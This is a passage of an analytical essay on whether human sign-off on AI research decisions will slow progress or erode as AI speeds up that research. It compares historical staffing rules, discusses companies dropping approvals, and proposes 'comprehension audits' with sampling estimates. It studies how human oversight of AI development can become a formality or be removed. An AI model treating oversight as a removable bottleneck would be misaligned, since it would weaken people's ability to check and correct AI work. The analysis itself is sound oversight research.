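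Competition affected the precedents too. United's extra pilot became harder to afford once rivals flew with two. But the second-pilot rule costs every large airline about the same, so no airline loses ground by obeying it. An AI company that chooses to keep a slow approval step has no such protection. Anthropic argues similarly that a pause in development by one company would change who is in front but achieve much less than a coordinated pause. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a company's leaders also have a selfish reason to keep people informed, because they don't want to lose their understanding of what they are building. That motive may preserve some review, but probably less when a rival is about to release a better model.

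### The case that sign-off will slow AI research

If sign-off slows AI research, the delay is most likely to come at the large decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. As the rest of the work speeds up, those choices take up a larger share of the total time. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in productivity to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. At that pace, a two-day wait for approval would hold up as much work as a 20-day wait used to.

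Approval delays could matter even more if AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. Progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1, because the extra research that better AI can do would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Adding a one-week approval to each year's worth of progress would lengthen the work by 2% today, but by almost 20% at that speed.

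A company could respond by dropping the approval, unless the law required it. Governments have required new signatures after disasters. A rule covering a few very large training runs would be easier to enforce than one covering every code change. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated AI research, which would give regulators a place to apply such a rule.

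### The case that it will not

The opposing argument is that companies control most of these approvals, so they can remove one that causes delay, give it to a machine, or keep it and spend less time on it. Even a law may not help much if it requires only a signature, since a reviewer can sign in seconds. Lorica reported that METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, which fits this argument.

Other obstacles may also matter much more than approval. Chan and colleagues name four: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. A person can review the plans for the next run while the current one is underway, so a week of review need not add a week to the schedule. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also treats computing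 power and training time as the main obstacles.

The absence of sign-off from these lists means little. Forethought's default scenario assumes that each company pursues its own short-term interests and that social factors don't slow progress, which rules out an effective sign-off mandate. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

Approvals that a company controls by itself will probably cause little delay. Anthropic has already removed most of its approvals of single commands, and every company has a reason to do the same elsewhere because the gain from shorter approvals is growing. A legally required approval for a few large decisions could cause real delay, particularly if progress became much faster, but none of the main AI laws contains one yet.

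### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Precedent | Early signs in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with substance | The remaining radiologist in the Swedish trial, who often overruled the software | Companies add reviewers as volume grows, test them with planted errors and accept delays |
| Kept as a formality | Cigna's batch denials and the foreclosure affidavits | Less time and fewer comments per change; reviewers can't explain what they approved |
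| Moved to fewer and larger decisions | Laboratory directors, who approve rules for releasing results instead of each result | People approve plans, budgets and categories of action |
| Removed | Flight engineers and elevator operators | Users switch prompts off, and companies make automated checks the default |

These outcomes can coexist in one company. Approval of individual commands is being removed, while code review on public projects shows some signs of becoming a formality. Moving approval to larger decisions may keep it useful for longer, because people have time to think about each one. But the approver may rely on a lot of work nobody has read, and each mistaken approval can do more damage.

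Outsiders can't easily tell a careful sign-off from an empty one. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of finished research and, at short notice, questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI's help. If they don't understand the work well enough, the company can't release anything that depends on it until they do. The consequences fall on the company, and individuals can't be punished, so that researchers don't become scapegoats. This is nearly the opposite of an engineer's stamp, which is supposed to ensure care by putting the engineer's own licence at risk.

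The audits check only a sample. If a fraction f of all pieces of work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability d is

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of a team's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% of the work would fail, and about 46,000 if one piece in 10,000 would. Such audits could reveal that a team has lost track of much of its own work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous change. No AI company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature.

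### What a few well-remembered cases can support

Four of the seven staffing requirements in the earlier table of durations have ended, and three remain in force. Even if these were a random sample of independent cases, the true share that eventually end could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%, at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because people remember the long disputes, and the cases are not all independent, because those of the flight engineer and United's third pilot arose in the same industry and involved the same union.

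People can also easily choose the precedent that suits their argument. AI research resembles elevators in that the owner can decide alone, nuclear power in that the worst accident would be very bad, and auditing in that errors may stay hidden for years. These comparisons suggest different outcomes, and we can't tell from history which resemblance matters most.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Cigna case shows that a legally required review can be completed without reading the file, and the Swedish trial shows that a person can keep making useful decisions alongside accurate software. The cases can also suggest what to look for, such as who can repeal a rule. They can't show how likely a given approval is to survive in AI research, or for how many years.

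More data may not settle the larger argument about how fast AI research will go. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how the research works, so they may interpret the same evidence differently. Whether reviewers catch errors is easier to settle. A company that planted 100 realistic errors among its ordinary code changes could estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about ten percentage points, though only for errors like those it planted.
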